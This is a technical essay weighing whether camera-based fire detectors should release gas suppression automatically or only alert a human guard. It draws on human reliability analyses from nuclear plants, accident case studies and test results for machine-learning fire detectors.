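Advocates of automatic release reply that an early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. If the guard is away or hesitates, the advisory design releases the gas no sooner than a system without a camera.

The growth formula gives an idea of how much a fire grows while the system waits for a conventional detector. Suppose the camera detects a fire at 42 kW and the conventional detector at 674 kW, the size a medium fire reaches after four minutes.

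| Growth class | Camera warns | Conventional detector responds | Time for a person to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 120 s | about 480 s | about 360 s |
| Medium | 60 s | 240 s | 180 s |
| Fast | 30 s | 120 s | 90 s |
| Ultra-fast | 15 s | 60 s | 45 s |

The warning is shortest for the fastest-growing fires, where people need it most. With a 30-second countdown, a camera that triggers suppression would start the discharge onto a medium-growth fire at 90 seconds, when the fire's output was about 95 kW. If the camera only raised an alarm and nobody acted on it, the conventional detector would trigger the discharge at 270 seconds, when the output was about 850 kW, nine times as much.

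These figures are based on a large gap in response time between the two detectors, which an owner can often reduce. In the tunnel tests, the response limits for heat-sensing cable and for infrared detectors with cameras were only 30 seconds apart, too little to justify much extra risk. Where flames spread quickly, the owner could install infrared flame detectors like those that already release water in explosives factories. These would respond faster than smoke or heat detectors but would not help with a fire that smoulders without flame.

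In the data hall, the smoke detector may even respond to a smouldering power supply before the camera does. In that case, keeping the camera advisory has little downside, but the camera also adds little beyond showing the guard which rack to check. In a warehouse of plastic pallets, the camera's earlier warning is more valuable, so more is lost if nobody acts on it.

An owner could also begin with an advisory camera and connect it to the valve later if its record is good. A year of service would give a fair estimate of the camera's false alarm rate in that building but almost no information about missed fires, because a site with one fire every 20 years would need about 6,000 years to collect the 300 fires that the test requires.

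## How fast and how reliably people respond to a fire alarm

The four positions differ first on how quickly and reliably people respond to an alarm. Most of the numbers come from nuclear power plants, where engineers have estimated human error for decades.

### From the alarm to the valve

The required time includes five human steps. In the data hall, the guard has to notice the alarm, work out which detector and room it came from, check the scene in person or on camera, decide whether to release the gas, and operate the control.

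Which step takes longest depends largely on the system's design. If a camera alarm includes an image, the guard can check it without walking to the scene, but a smoke detector sends no image, so the guard has to go and look. Deciding can take longest where a discharge is expensive, because the guard may want a manager's approval first. Releasing the suppressant takes seconds from a control at the desk but minutes if the guard has to go to a valve beside the cylinders.

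A person responding to a fire alarm can fail in three ways. They may not act, perhaps because they are away or think the alarm is false. They may act too late, or they may do the wrong thing, such as opening the valve for the wrong zone or stopping a system that was about to put out a real fire.

Let *n* be the chance that the guard does not act, *l* the chance that the action comes too late, and *e* the chance that it is the wrong action. The chance of a correct release in time, which the earlier examples called *c*, is then

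c = (1 − n)(1 − l)(1 − e)

The chance of being late, *l*, is easy to underestimate because both the required time and the available time vary. Suppose the guard takes 60 seconds in 30% of alarms, 120 seconds in 40%, 180 seconds in 20% and 300 seconds in 10%. Suppose also that the fire allows 90, 150 or 240 seconds, with the chances below.

| Time available | Chance of that fire | Chance that the guard takes longer | Contribution to *l* |
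|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 150 s | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 240 s | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The guard is therefore too late for 28% of fires, even though the average response takes 132 seconds and the average time available is 183 seconds. An owner who compared only these averages would expect the guard to have 51 seconds to spare.

If the guard also fails to act on 3% of real alarms and does the wrong thing on 2%, then *c* is 0.97 × 0.72 × 0.98, or about 68%. This is much lower than the 95% in the earlier examples, mostly because of late responses. If a live picture saved 45 seconds on every response, the guard would be late for 14% of fires and *c* would rise to about 82%.

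These figures are based on the assumption that slow responses and fast fires are unrelated. But a fast fire may fill the camera image with smoke or frighten the guard, so slow responses may well be more common in fast fires.

### How analysts estimate human error

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. The best-known source of such estimates is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft that became final in 1983. In its method, the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), an analyst breaks a job into small tasks, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. The NRC includes the handbook's tables in its course on human reliability.

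The final edition gives the chance that a whole control-room team will fail to diagnose a problem within a given time after a compelling signal that something is wrong.

| Time since the signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. Analysts following the handbook use the upper bound if training has not covered the event or if some operators would not recognize its pattern of alarms. A team facing a confusing set of cues can therefore need about 20 minutes to become as reliable as a well-prepared team is at 10.

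Stress raises the chance of error in later tasks too. For experienced staff doing step-by-step work, the handbook doubles the error probability under moderately high stress and multiplies it by five under extreme stress. For work that requires them to keep track of several changing things at once, it multiplies the probability by five under moderately high stress and sets it at a flat 25% under extreme stress.

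These values do not apply directly to a guard responding to a camera alarm. A reactor team may have to make sense of dozens of alarms, whereas the guard has one alarm and a picture, so the guard should reach a diagnosis faster. But the guard may be alone and poorly trained. A 30-second countdown is shorter than the shortest time in the table, for which the handbook gives no chance of success, so the table cannot help an owner choose between 20-second and 40-second countdowns.

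Later methods consider the causes of an error as well as the time. One of them, the cause-based decision tree method, uses eight branching diagrams. Four cover whether the information was available, whether anyone paid attention to it, whether they read it correctly, and whether it matched what they had been told to expect. The other four cover the written procedure, including whether a person might skip a step, misread the procedure's logic or deliberately disobey its instructions. The analyst answers the questions along each diagram to arrive at an error probability.

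The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, which calculates the probability from the ways a person's thinking can fail and the conditions that make each failure more likely. A related NRC method for events inside a plant at power also models uncertainty about time, which was the problem in the guard example above.

### Guidelines for fires

A fire can damage cables, block a route with smoke and set off misleading alarms, so the ordinary estimates of human reliability need adjusting. The standard US method is in *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*, which the NRC published in 2012 as NUREG-1921. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is the power industry's research body.

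Analysts begin by defining each human failure precisely. The guidelines cover failures to manually release fixed suppression systems, as well as harmful actions an operator takes because of a false instrument reading or alarm.

Next comes a feasibility check. The fire must allow more time than the action takes. There must also be:

- enough people
- a clear cue
- a procedure that staff have trained on
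- a route they can use
- the right tools
- equipment that still works

The analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to any action that fails the check, however skilled the staff are. The data hall's guard would fail on an ordinary night if the only manual release were inside the smoke-filled room.

The guidelines describe three levels of analysis for feasible actions. Screening assigns deliberately pessimistic values so that analysts can set aside actions that hardly affect the result. Scoping takes more work and gives less pessimistic values. A detailed analysis applies an existing method, such as the decision trees, to the particular fire and accounts for conditions such as stress, workload, communication and the layout of the controls. Analysts are expected to talk through the actions with plant staff and walk the route.

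They also have to check whether one guard's error makes the other's more likely, because two guards, like paired detectors, protect much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a supervisor who asks "false alarm again?" before looking at the picture adds very little protection.

### Very early smoke warnings in nuclear plants

*Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire* (Taylor, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), known as NUREG-2180, studies the situation closest to a guard responding to a camera alarm. It covers sensitive smoke detectors inside electrical cabinets, many of which draw air through a pipe to a sensor. These detectors can respond while a part is overheating, before it catches fire.

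The detectors alert a person to stand beside the cabinet with an extinguisher, ready for the first flame, but do not release any suppressant themselves. If that person does not arrive in time, the plant relies on its ordinary firefighting. The study therefore measures how reliably people get ready to fight a fire after a warning, which advisory cameras and human confirmation also depend on.

*Human Reliability Analysis for Implementation of Incipient Fire Detectors in Fire PRAs* (Cooper, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2017) describes work that took more than six years and included over 350 tests. The information about people is much more limited and comes mainly from interviews and surveys at a few plants.

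#### What people do after an alert

Control-room operators see the alert, find the matching procedure and identify the cabinet or row of cabinets. They send the nearest field operator there, then call a technician, who brings a portable smoke sensor to find the faulty part. If the smoke reaches a higher level, the system gives a full alarm and the control room calls the fire brigade.

| Step | Time |
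|---|---|
| Control room identifies the location and calls the field operator | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Field operator travels to the cabinet and stands ready | 2 to 8 minutes |
| Technician collects equipment and travels | 5 to 11 minutes |
| Technician finds the right cabinet among 3, 6 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 minutes |
| Technician finds the faulty part | 3 to 4 minutes |

The field operator is ready 3 to 10 minutes after the alert. Finding the faulty part in a row of ten cabinets takes 23 to 30 minutes from when the technician is called. A camera that showed which rack was smoking could remove much of that search.

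Two plants supplied the times. One reported travel times of 2 to 8 minutes and the other 3 to 4 minutes. Nobody checked the field operators' or technicians' times by walking the routes, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that each plant measure its own times.

After finding the fault, staff still have to decide what to do about it. In some plants, the control room can cut power to a whole cabinet within seconds, but cutting power to only part of one can take several steps on site, and staff have to consider what else will stop working. The study suggests deciding in advance which switch isolates each cabinet and posting this where responders will see it. This would also help a guard switch off a smoking power supply without shutting down half the data hall.

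#### How long the fire allows

Available time is the time from the alert to the first flame. Records of past fires show that it varies from minutes to hours, so Taylor and colleagues represented it as a distribution with four bands. The table gives the results for fires that begin with a detectable overheating stage.

| Detector inside the cabinet | One fire in ten is flaming within | Flaming within 30 minutes | Flaming within about an hour | Chance that the field operator fails |
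|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud chamber | 12 minutes | 23% | 40% | 0.046% |
| Ionization | 8 minutes | 33% | 55% | 1.7% |
| Light-scattering | 6 minutes | 41% | 65% | 4.6% |

The people, route and training are the same in every row. In theory, a detector that warns a few minutes earlier makes failure up to 100 times less likely. Surprisingly, the ordinary ionization detector did better than the more sensitive light-scattering ones.

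The light-scattering figure of 4.6% is the average failure probability across four groups of fires, weighted by each group's share. The 10% of fires that are flaming within 6 minutes often leave too little time for someone who needs 3 to 10 minutes, so the study assigns them a failure probability of 0.3. It assigns 0.05 to the 31% that flame between 6 and 30 minutes, 0.001 to the 24% that flame between 30 minutes and an hour, and 0.0001 to the 35% that take longer. The first two groups account for nearly all of the 4.6%.

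Those probabilities are judgements, and the one behind the cloud chamber's result looks optimistic. The study treats the whole first band, from 0 to 12 minutes, as feasible because 12 minutes is longer than the slowest response, and assigns it a failure probability of 0.001. But most people would not respond in time to a fire that flames four minutes after the alert.

A simple check assumes that fires are spread evenly within each band and responses evenly between 3 and 10 minutes. The field operator is then too late for 54% of the fires in the cloud chamber's first band, or about 5% of all fires with an overheating stage. The same assumption gives about 8% for the ionization detector and 10% for the light-scattering ones. An even spread may put too many fires in the first few minutes, but the check suggests that the cloud chamber's advantage could be closer to twofold than a hundredfold,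 and that 1 failure in 2,000 is too optimistic.

The study's results also depend heavily on the slowest responses. When Taylor and colleagues assumed that every response took five minutes, the failure probability with an ionization detector fell from 1.7% to about 0.1%. Moving the responder's post closer to the cabinets might reduce that probability as much as buying a better detector.

#### The conditions behind the low error rates

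The study uses a failure probability of 0.0001 for the control-room operators with every detector. In the decision tree method, seven of the eight diagrams gave a negligible chance of error. The eighth, which covers missing a step in the procedure, gave 0.001, and this falls to about 0.0001 when colleagues are able to catch the mistake. A second method, SPAR-H, which adjusts a basic error rate for eight conditions such as stress and training, gave 0.0002.

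Those results depend on conditions that Taylor and colleagues describe as a good or best case. The alert appears on a front panel that somebody is always watching. Operators have trained to "drop everything" when it sounds, there are few nuisance alarms, and the shift is fully staffed. The nearest field operator has fire brigade training and stays at the cabinet until the danger is over.

A data hall with one guard, who also signs in visitors and patrols the car park, would meet few of these conditions. Nobody else would be there to catch a mistake, and the guard could be ten minutes' walk from the desk when the alarm sounded. Applying the 0.0001 figure to such a guard would be a serious error.

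The study's discussion of stress is more realistic than its error rates suggest. According to the study, some time pressure helps by getting people moving, but too much makes them perform worse. Not knowing how much time they have before the fire gets out of hand can also cause stress, as can the fear that a cabinet will explode when somebody opens it.

#### What the 2024 supplement changed

The NRC and EPRI issued a supplement under the same title in May 2024. It added fires from 2010 to 2014 and reclassified some older fires, but did not change the human error probabilities.

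| Input | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power cabinet fires with no detectable overheating stage | 50% | 41% |
| Low-voltage control cabinet fires with no such stage | 28% | 10% |
| Average time to put out a fire, responder at the cabinet | 3.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Average time to put out a fire, responder only in the room | 5.2 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The first two rows matter most. According to the supplement, the result is more sensitive to the share of fires without an overheating stage than to any other input tested. The detector gives no early warning for 41% of power cabinet fires, so even a perfect responder would gain no head start in those cases. An owner who expects slow, smoky fires in a data hall should therefore check how many past fires there began suddenly.

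The times in the last two rows are averages from an exponential model. In this model, the chance that a fire is still burning after *t* minutes is e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of fires put out per minute of firefighting. For a responder at the cabinet, the chance of failing to put the fire out within ten minutes is 3.9% at the older rate of 0.324 per minute and 2.1% at the newer rate of 0.385. The data are sparse, though. The 2016 rate for a responder in the room came from only six fires, which took 31 minutes in total to put out.

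### The dispute over how much credit people deserve

Plants use these results to claim credit, a reduction in their calculated fire risk. *Risk-Reduction Credit for Very Early Warning Fire Detection at Nuclear Power Plants* (Gallucci, 2019) argues that the credit is too large. Gallucci, now retired, reviewed an earlier proposal at the NRC, so he writes as a participant in the dispute.

By that account, a plant first asked for credit for a 100-fold reduction in risk. The NRC's reviewers favoured a factor of about 5, but the agency allowed up to 50. The figure of 50 turned out to depend on a mistake in the event tree, the branching diagram of possible outcomes. The 2016 study then gave a factor of up to 9.

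Gallucci objects to three assumptions about people, including that operators drop everything for an alert when nothing is burning. He expects them to respond less urgently, such as by asking a colleague to check during rounds. In a formal 2016 objection within the NRC, he added that this assumption came from procedures at the Harris plant in North Carolina, which had already used the larger credit and had an interest in the result.

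His second objection, the most convincing of the three, is that nobody will stand beside a cabinet indefinitely. With a cloud chamber detector, 60% of the fires take more than an hour to flame, and one plant reported about one nuisance alarm a month. A responder who has already waited an hour beside a cold cabinet several times has good reason to leave. If the fire starts after the responder leaves, the early warning has gained very little.

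The third concerns how quickly a waiting responder puts the fire out. The 2016 study used a 3.1-minute average from fires in main control rooms, which are always staffed and tend to have less severe fires. Other electrical fires took an average of 10.2 minutes to put out. Welding fires took 9.3 minutes, even though a fire watch normally stands by.

Gallucci recalculated one of the study's examples with different averages. The chance that the fire would do serious damage before it was put out was 0.11 with the control-room average, which gives the factor of 9 (1/0.11). It was 0.16 with the study's own 5.2-minute average for other rooms, a factor of about 6, and 0.31 with the ordinary average for electrical fires, a factor of about 3.

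Gallucci's own method gives a maximum improvement factor of about 5 over ordinary ceiling detectors, with which 41% of fires would do the damage. The study's factor of 9 is relative to having no suppression at all, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Relative to no suppression, Gallucci's best case would be about 14 (1/0.070). His calculation keeps the study's 0.046% chance that a responder fails to arrive, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens after the responder gets there.

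The dispute shows that a guard can respond quickly to an alarm from a data hall camera and still miss a fire. If the guard looks at a doubtful picture, sees no flame and goes back to other work, a smouldering power supply can burst into flame with nobody watching. Repeating the alarm when the smoke thickens would protect against this better than telling the guard to stay alert.

### Accidents in which the human step failed

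In June 2021, a fire destroyed a warehouse of the online retailer Coupang in Icheon, South Korea. *Did Someone Turn Off the Sprinkler* (Kim) reports that the head of the provincial fire service said the sprinklers had started 8 minutes late. *Coupang Officials Ignore 'Boy Who Cried Wolf' Despite Two Reports* (Kim) describes a worker's petition claiming that security guards had dismissed two reports of the fire as a false alarm. Police later accused control-room staff of resetting the alarm six times because they thought it was false. If the accusations are right, the guards failed to act on a real fire, and the control-room staff delayed a working system by resetting the alarm.

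A clearer case of someone stopping a working system occurred in August 2024, when an electric car caught fire in an underground car park beneath an apartment complex in Incheon. Fire officials found that an employee had pressed the button that stops the sprinkler valve soon after the alarm, then reversed it about five minutes later. By then the fire had apparently damaged the signal line, and the sprinklers never worked. Being able to reverse a mistaken stop is therefore a safeguard only while the wiring still works.

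When the warship USS *Bonhomme Richard* burned for days in San Diego in July 2020, the crew's main error was failing to act. The US Navy's investigation found that they never used the ship's foam system, which a push button could have started. No crew member the investigators interviewed had considered pressing the button or knew exactly where it was and what it did. Poor maintenance had left the system unready, so pressing the button might not have saved the ship. The response was also late because a sailor who noticed haze in a storage area did not report it at once.

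At Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, people acted on the alarm but too late. The New York Times reported that a guard went to check the attic of the sacristy, a smaller building next door, when the fire was in the cathedral's attic. About half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The cathedral's attic had no sprinklers, so the delay did not hold up a suppression system. The delay happened because people misunderstood where the alarm was, and a camera picture labelled with the right location would probably have prevented it.

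The ferry *Norman Atlantic* caught fire in the Adriatic in December 2014. Italian investigators found that the crew had opened the drencher, a ship's deluge system, on the wrong vehicle deck, so the water fell where there was no fire. When a system has several zones and its confirmation button is labelled only "release", a person under pressure still has to choose the right zone, which is the hardest part of the decision.

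In these accidents, the response usually failed before anyone had a clear view of the fire, because staff doubted the alarm, misread its location or did not know the control. Automatic release might have helped in Icheon and Incheon, but only if staff could not have reset or stopped it. The sprinklers in both places were already meant to start without human approval, so these cases are evidence against letting staff easily stop the release at least as much as against requiring human confirmation.

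Accident reports cannot show how often such errors happen, because nobody opens an inquiry when a guard sees a smoking power supply, switches it off and notes it in a logbook. Even if guards handled 999 of 1,000 real alarms correctly, the public record would consist almost entirely of the one they handled wrongly. Large fires are also overrepresented in the record, and a person is more likely to have done something wrong in those.

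### What drills can measure

Exercises avoid much of this bias because the observer also counts the successes. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues checked ASEP, a simplified relative of THERP, against how individual nuclear operators performed critical tasks in simulator exams. Such exams are a fairer source than accidents, but the candidates know that something is about to go wrong, whereas a guard on a night shift doesn't. Tunnel and ship operators would be a closer match for fire suppression because they choose zones and open valves, but they too would need unannounced exercises.

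Some plants already run realistic training. Taylor and colleagues describe one where a trainer hides a smoking wire in a room and technicians have to find it with a portable detector. The course lasts about four hours, and staff repeat it every two years. At another plant, people who use thermal cameras spend a week on an outside course and more than 100 hours working with the camera.

The owner of the data hall could do something similar by sending recorded fire pictures to the guard's screen at random times, with the gas isolated. The useful results would be the number of wrong actions and the full spread of response times, because an average would hide the slow responses that caused most of the failures in the guard example.

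Even a good programme of drills can establish only modest reliability. If the guard is too late or wrong in 3 of 60 drills, the estimated failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,000 drills without a failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000, the figure the nuclear study uses for its control rooms, would take about 30,000.

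No single site will run that many. For a guard whom the owner has tested, a failure rate of several per cent is a more defensible assumption than the nuclear study's lowest figures. An untested guard working alone could fail much more often.

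## How often machine-learning detectors are wrong, and whether people correct them

The four positions also depend on how often the detector is wrong and whether a person notices. An owner can let the detector open the valve without confirmation if its false alarms are rare enough. If they are common, a guard has to reject them, and must be able to tell from the room or the picture that the detector is wrong. Researchers have measured detectors' errors on selected pictures and clips, but those figures are a poor guide to how often a detector will be wrong over a year in a real building.

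### Tests on video clips

In the video test by Dumitru and Spînu, the full chain of checks cut false alarms from 52% of harmless clips to 4% and missed one fire clip in 24. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the persistence check, but they compared only the raw detector with the full chain, so that check's exact contribution is unknown.

The false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 6% for fire and from 22% to 0% for smoke. These percentages are consistent with 16 harmless clips in the fire group and 9 in the smoke group. With only nine clips, the true smoke rate could still be as high as 28%.

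Requiring a detection to persist for several frames removes brief errors, such as a momentary reflection that looks like flame, but not errors that repeat in every frame. The same researchers' number-plate reader had this limitation. Combining several frames raised the number of plates it read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33, but it misread the other six in almost every frame, for example by confusing 5 with S. A fire detector would likewise mistake a wall lamp in the data hall for flame in every frame.

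Falling water may be another persistent cause of false alarms. *Image-Based Fire Detection in Industrial Environments with YOLOv4* (2022), a study of cameras in places such as warehouses, reports that its detector classified water from the ceiling as smoke and very bright lights as fire. If a camera controls when the water stops, mistaking the water for smoke could keep a discharge going after the fire is out.

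### Tests on still pictures

Dumitru and Spînu also tested their system on the 4,306 still images from the public D-Fire dataset that Sandireddy used. The persistence check cannot work on a single image, so this test covered only the checks on confidence, size and colour.

| Detector | Fire or smoke pictures detected | False alarms on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dumitru and Spînu, raw | 89.7% | 19.4% |
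| Dumitru and Spînu, with single-frame checks | 53.6% | 8.9% |
| Sandireddy, YOLOv8n at threshold 0.25 | 95.7% | 2.4% |
| Sandireddy, YOLOv5s at threshold 0.25 | 97.7% | 2.9% |

The single-frame checks halved the false alarms but rejected more than a third of the fire and smoke pictures. The colour check alone rejected about a fifth. These rejections matter less on video, because a fire that fails the checks in one frame may pass them in the next. Failed checks could still delay the alarm, and the video result covers only whether each clip triggered an alarm, not how soon.

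The difference between the two research projects is more worrying for a buyer. Dumitru and Spînu's raw detector missed more fires than Sandireddy's detectors and gave several times as many false alarms, so a different threshold cannot explain the gap. Sandireddy's detectors were trained on other pictures from the D-Fire collection. Dumitru and Spînu used a ready-made model and do not report what pictures it was trained on. If it was not trained on D-Fire, the gap gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a detector can lose in unfamiliar scenes, such as the buyer's own building.

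With Sandireddy's threshold for a 5% miss rate, both detectors met the target on average, but not for every kind of picture, even among familiar ones.

| Picture shows | YOLOv8n detects | YOLOv5s detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Fire only | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Smoke only | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The detectors did worst on pictures of smoke without flame, which is often the first sign of a fire, when an alarm would be most useful. Easier pictures, which showed both fire and smoke, raised the average. An owner worried about smouldering power supplies could set a separate threshold for smoke, as Sandireddy proposes to do next, but would get more false alarms from steam and dust.

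### The 2019 fire-watch test

In the 2019 fire-watch study, Al Rashdan and colleagues tested a neural network on 62 industrial videos, half of which showed fire. They reported that it missed no fires and raised false alarms on 8% of the videos without fire, which looks better than any of the newer results above.

The 8% false-alarm rate does not fit 31 harmless videos, since two false alarms would be 6% and three would be 10%. The results for the simpler colour rule do fit, since the 61% of fire videos it caught is 19 of 31. The network may have judged fewer videos, because it received a stretch of video only if flame-coloured patches appeared in ten successive frames, taken one second apart. Two false alarms in 24 to 26 videos would round to 8%. The published tables give only proportions, so nobody can confirm this from the report.

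If the researchers left out some harmless videos because nothing in them was flame-coloured, the actual false alarm rate was lower than 8%. If they left out fire videos for the same reason, the claim of no missed fires overstates the system's performance. Even if the network classified all 31 fire videos and missed none, its actual miss rate could still be about 9%.

The way the test counted alarms also improved the network's results. The network classified each ten-second window, and the researchers counted a video as fire if the network classified most of its windows as fire. Some videos lasted 15 minutes, and a real alarm has to sound sooner than that, so the results for single windows are more relevant. The network missed 5% of the fire windows and gave false alarms on 15% of the harmless ones.

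### From clips to alarms per year

A building owner needs to know how many false alarms each camera will give in a year, but a clip-level rate counts false alarms per clip, not over time. One false alarm in 25 clips would mean about 58 a day if each clip lasted a minute, and about 6 a day if each lasted ten minutes. Neither figure predicts the rate in a data hall, where a camera mostly records the same dark racks.

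A test of another kind of camera alarm shows how much false-alarm rates can depend on the scene. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested software that detects when someone has covered or tampered with a camera. One simple method, which compares the spread of brightness from one frame to the next, gave no false alarms in 8.6 hours of ordinary footage. On half an hour of footage with camera shake, bad weather and similar disturbances, it gave false alarms at a rate of 46 an hour. Testing on ordinary footage alone would not have shown that the method would be nearly useless in a place like a windy car park.

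The study's best method gave no false alarms in the two sets, which total 9.09 hours, but that is too short to establish a low yearly rate. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with the result at that threshold is 3/9.09, or about 0.33 an hour. For one camera, that is 7.9 a day, or almost 2,900 a year.

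An owner can use the same calculation to decide how long to test. To show with 95% confidence that a camera gives no more than one false alarm in 100 days, the owner needs about 300 camera-days without a false alarm. Fifty cameras could collect that in six days, but a test spread over a year would be much more convincing because it would include the low winter sun, the summer maintenance shutdown and the Christmas lights.

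Field figures on how often detectors are wrong, and whether people correct them, are scarce. Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers* (2026) describes two cameras that went into service in August 2026, with a dispatcher checking each alert. By late September the cameras had sent one alert, for a real grass fire, a minute before the first emergency call. Deputy fire chief Raymond Lane said there had been no false alerts.

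Two cameras over less than two months make at most about 110 camera-days. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a rate of up to ten per camera a year. Lane may also have counted only the alerts that reached his department, which would leave out any that dispatchers rejected. The record is encouraging, but results from outdoor cameras that search hillsides for smoke are weak evidence of how a camera would perform in a server room.

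### Why most alarms are false when fires are rare

Even a detector that rarely gives a false alarm can produce almost nothing else. Let *N* be the number of cameras, *r* the number of false alarms per camera a year, *f* the number of fires a year at the site and *d* the share of fires that the system detects. The share of alarms that are real is then

fd / (fd + Nr)

A hypothetical site has 50 cameras, and each gives one false alarm every 100 days. The site has one fire every ten years on average, and the cameras detect 95% of fires. It would get about 182 false alarms a year (50 × 365/100) and 0.095 true alarms (0.1 × 0.95), so roughly one alarm in 1,900 would be real.

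The table shows how that share changes when one input changes.

| Change | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The cameras detect every fire | 182 | 1 in 1,800 |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 18 | 1 in 190 |
| False alarms are a hundred times rarer | 1.8 | 1 in 20 |
| The site has one fire a year | 182 | 1 in 190 |

Better detection hardly affects the share of alarms that are real, since it can add at most one real alarm every 200 years. The owner can raise that share much more by removing causes of false alarms. This may be easier than it sounds, because a few badly placed cameras could account for most of the 182 false alarms, and moving one lamp might prevent dozens a year.

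Under automatic release, this site would have a discharge every two days, which no owner would tolerate. A guard who approved only 1 false alarm in 100 would reduce unneeded discharges a hundredfold, to about 1.8 a year. If the same guard approved 95% of real alarms, there would still be about 20 unneeded discharges for every correct one. Human confirmation alone therefore does not make a detector with this many false alarms suitable for releasing gas.

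### The water monitor and the picture of flames

On 19 November 2026, a ceiling-mounted water cannon in an indoor food hall at the Wanlong ski resort in Hebei, China, sprayed a barbecue stall, hitting a sign with a picture of burning charcoal. Videos spread quickly, and many viewers joked that an AI could not tell a picture from a fire. The Russian newspaper AiF reported as fact that an AI had mistaken the picture for a fire, and added that specialists were looking for a fault in the neural network.

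The resort gave a different explanation. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *河北万龙滑雪场餐厅一喷淋意外启动* (2026), an internal check found that the system had detected heat from a charcoal grill behind the sign. A customer told the newspaper that the water started soon after her lamb skewer went on the grill. Nobody was hurt, and staff shut the monitor off, cleaned up in about 20 minutes and changed the angle of the grill.

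Beijing News' *一滑雪场餐饮区消防水炮意外喷水* (2026) also quotes staff who blamed the barbecue. 許, in *AI誤判？* on the Hong Kong site HK01, relays a report that the resort and the fire department had checked the device. The device, according to that report, was an infrared heat-sensing system with no image recognition. This explanation is plausible and fits the customer's account, but the resort had an interest in promoting it, and none of the articles names the device or includes its alarm record.

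If the resort is right, the case is not evidence about the error rate of machine-learning detectors, but it is still a good example of an unneeded discharge. The resort said the system had worked normally, and in a narrow sense it had, since charcoal was burning. The sensor measured the heat correctly but could not determine that it came from cooking. A neural network that recognized flames perfectly could have released the water for the same reason, whereas a cook at the stall would have rejected the alarm at once.

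The case also shows a weakness in combining sensors. If the resort had required both a heat sensor and a camera to detect a fire before releasing water, the grill would have set off the heat sensor and the sign might have set off the camera. The system could then have released water because of two unrelated, harmless causes.

### After many false alarms

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The staff accused of resetting the alarm six times at the Icheon warehouse may be an example, but an accident cannot show how much earlier false alarms influenced them.

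Laboratory experiments are better suited to that question. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reviews several in which people worked with an imperfect detector. Studies from 2005, 2007 and 2011 found that false alarms often harmed people's performance and trust more than misses did. Most of the experiments used difficult detection tasks. A 2006 study that compared easy misses with easy false alarms found that both affected trust similarly.

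If a guard can tell at a glance that a fire camera has flagged a lamp, the false alarm may do no more damage than an equally obvious miss. If the guard has to walk to the far end of the building to check, the experiments on difficult tasks are probably the closer match. None of these experiments tested guards and fire alarms over months, so their results can't be used to predict how many real alarms a guard will ignore after 182 false ones.

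Anyone guarding the invented site above would find it hard to keep checking alarms carefully. A guard who covers a quarter of the hours for five years has about an 89% chance of never seeing a real alarm. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take all the guards together only 15 hours a year, so the checks would cost the owner little. But the guards would have to check the last alarm as carefully as the first, after years in which a careless check would have made no difference.

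People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an obvious error. According to Müller, people seem to use their own perception to judge what an AI can detect. They tend to distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on pictures they find easy. A guard who sees the camera flag the same wall lamp every week may decide that it is useless, although it may be very good at detecting smoke. Viewers of the Wanlong video made a similar inference when they saw water hitting painted flames and assumed that the paint had set off the machine.

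Müller's own experiments suggest that instructions may not correct such judgements. Participants rated a simulated AI that marked people near railway tracks. They had first watched a video explaining that the AI only detected people and could not assess danger. Yet a person's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor. If an owner asks guards to rate a fire camera, their ratings might likewise depend more on how frightening its last error was than on how often it is wrong.

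Dumitru and Spînu's system limits repeated alarms with a cooldown after each alert, during which it sends no more alerts for the same location. This would keep one lamp from triggering an alert to the guard every minute, but a real fire that started beside the lamp during the cooldown might not trigger a new alert. The cooldown for a camera used with a gas suppression system should therefore be short, or end early if the detected area grows.

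### Accepting the machine's verdict

A person can also accept the detector's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. A guard with this bias might approve a release because the screen shows a red box labelled "fire", or overlook a smoking power supply because the screen shows no box.

The cry-wolf effect makes a guard less likely to release the gas after a real alarm, while automation bias makes a guard more likely to release it after a false one. These effects do not cancel out, because they can affect different images. A guard may dismiss a faint plume as another false alarm and, the next night, release the gas because the detector flagged a vivid orange reflection as fire.

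Müller describes a 2024 fault-finding experiment in which people often failed to spot faults the AI had missed. When the AI missed a fault and also highlighted an area with nothing wrong, people's performance suffered more than it did from the two errors separately. The equivalent in fire detection would be a box around a lamp that draws the guard's eye away from thin, unmarked smoke in another corner of the picture.

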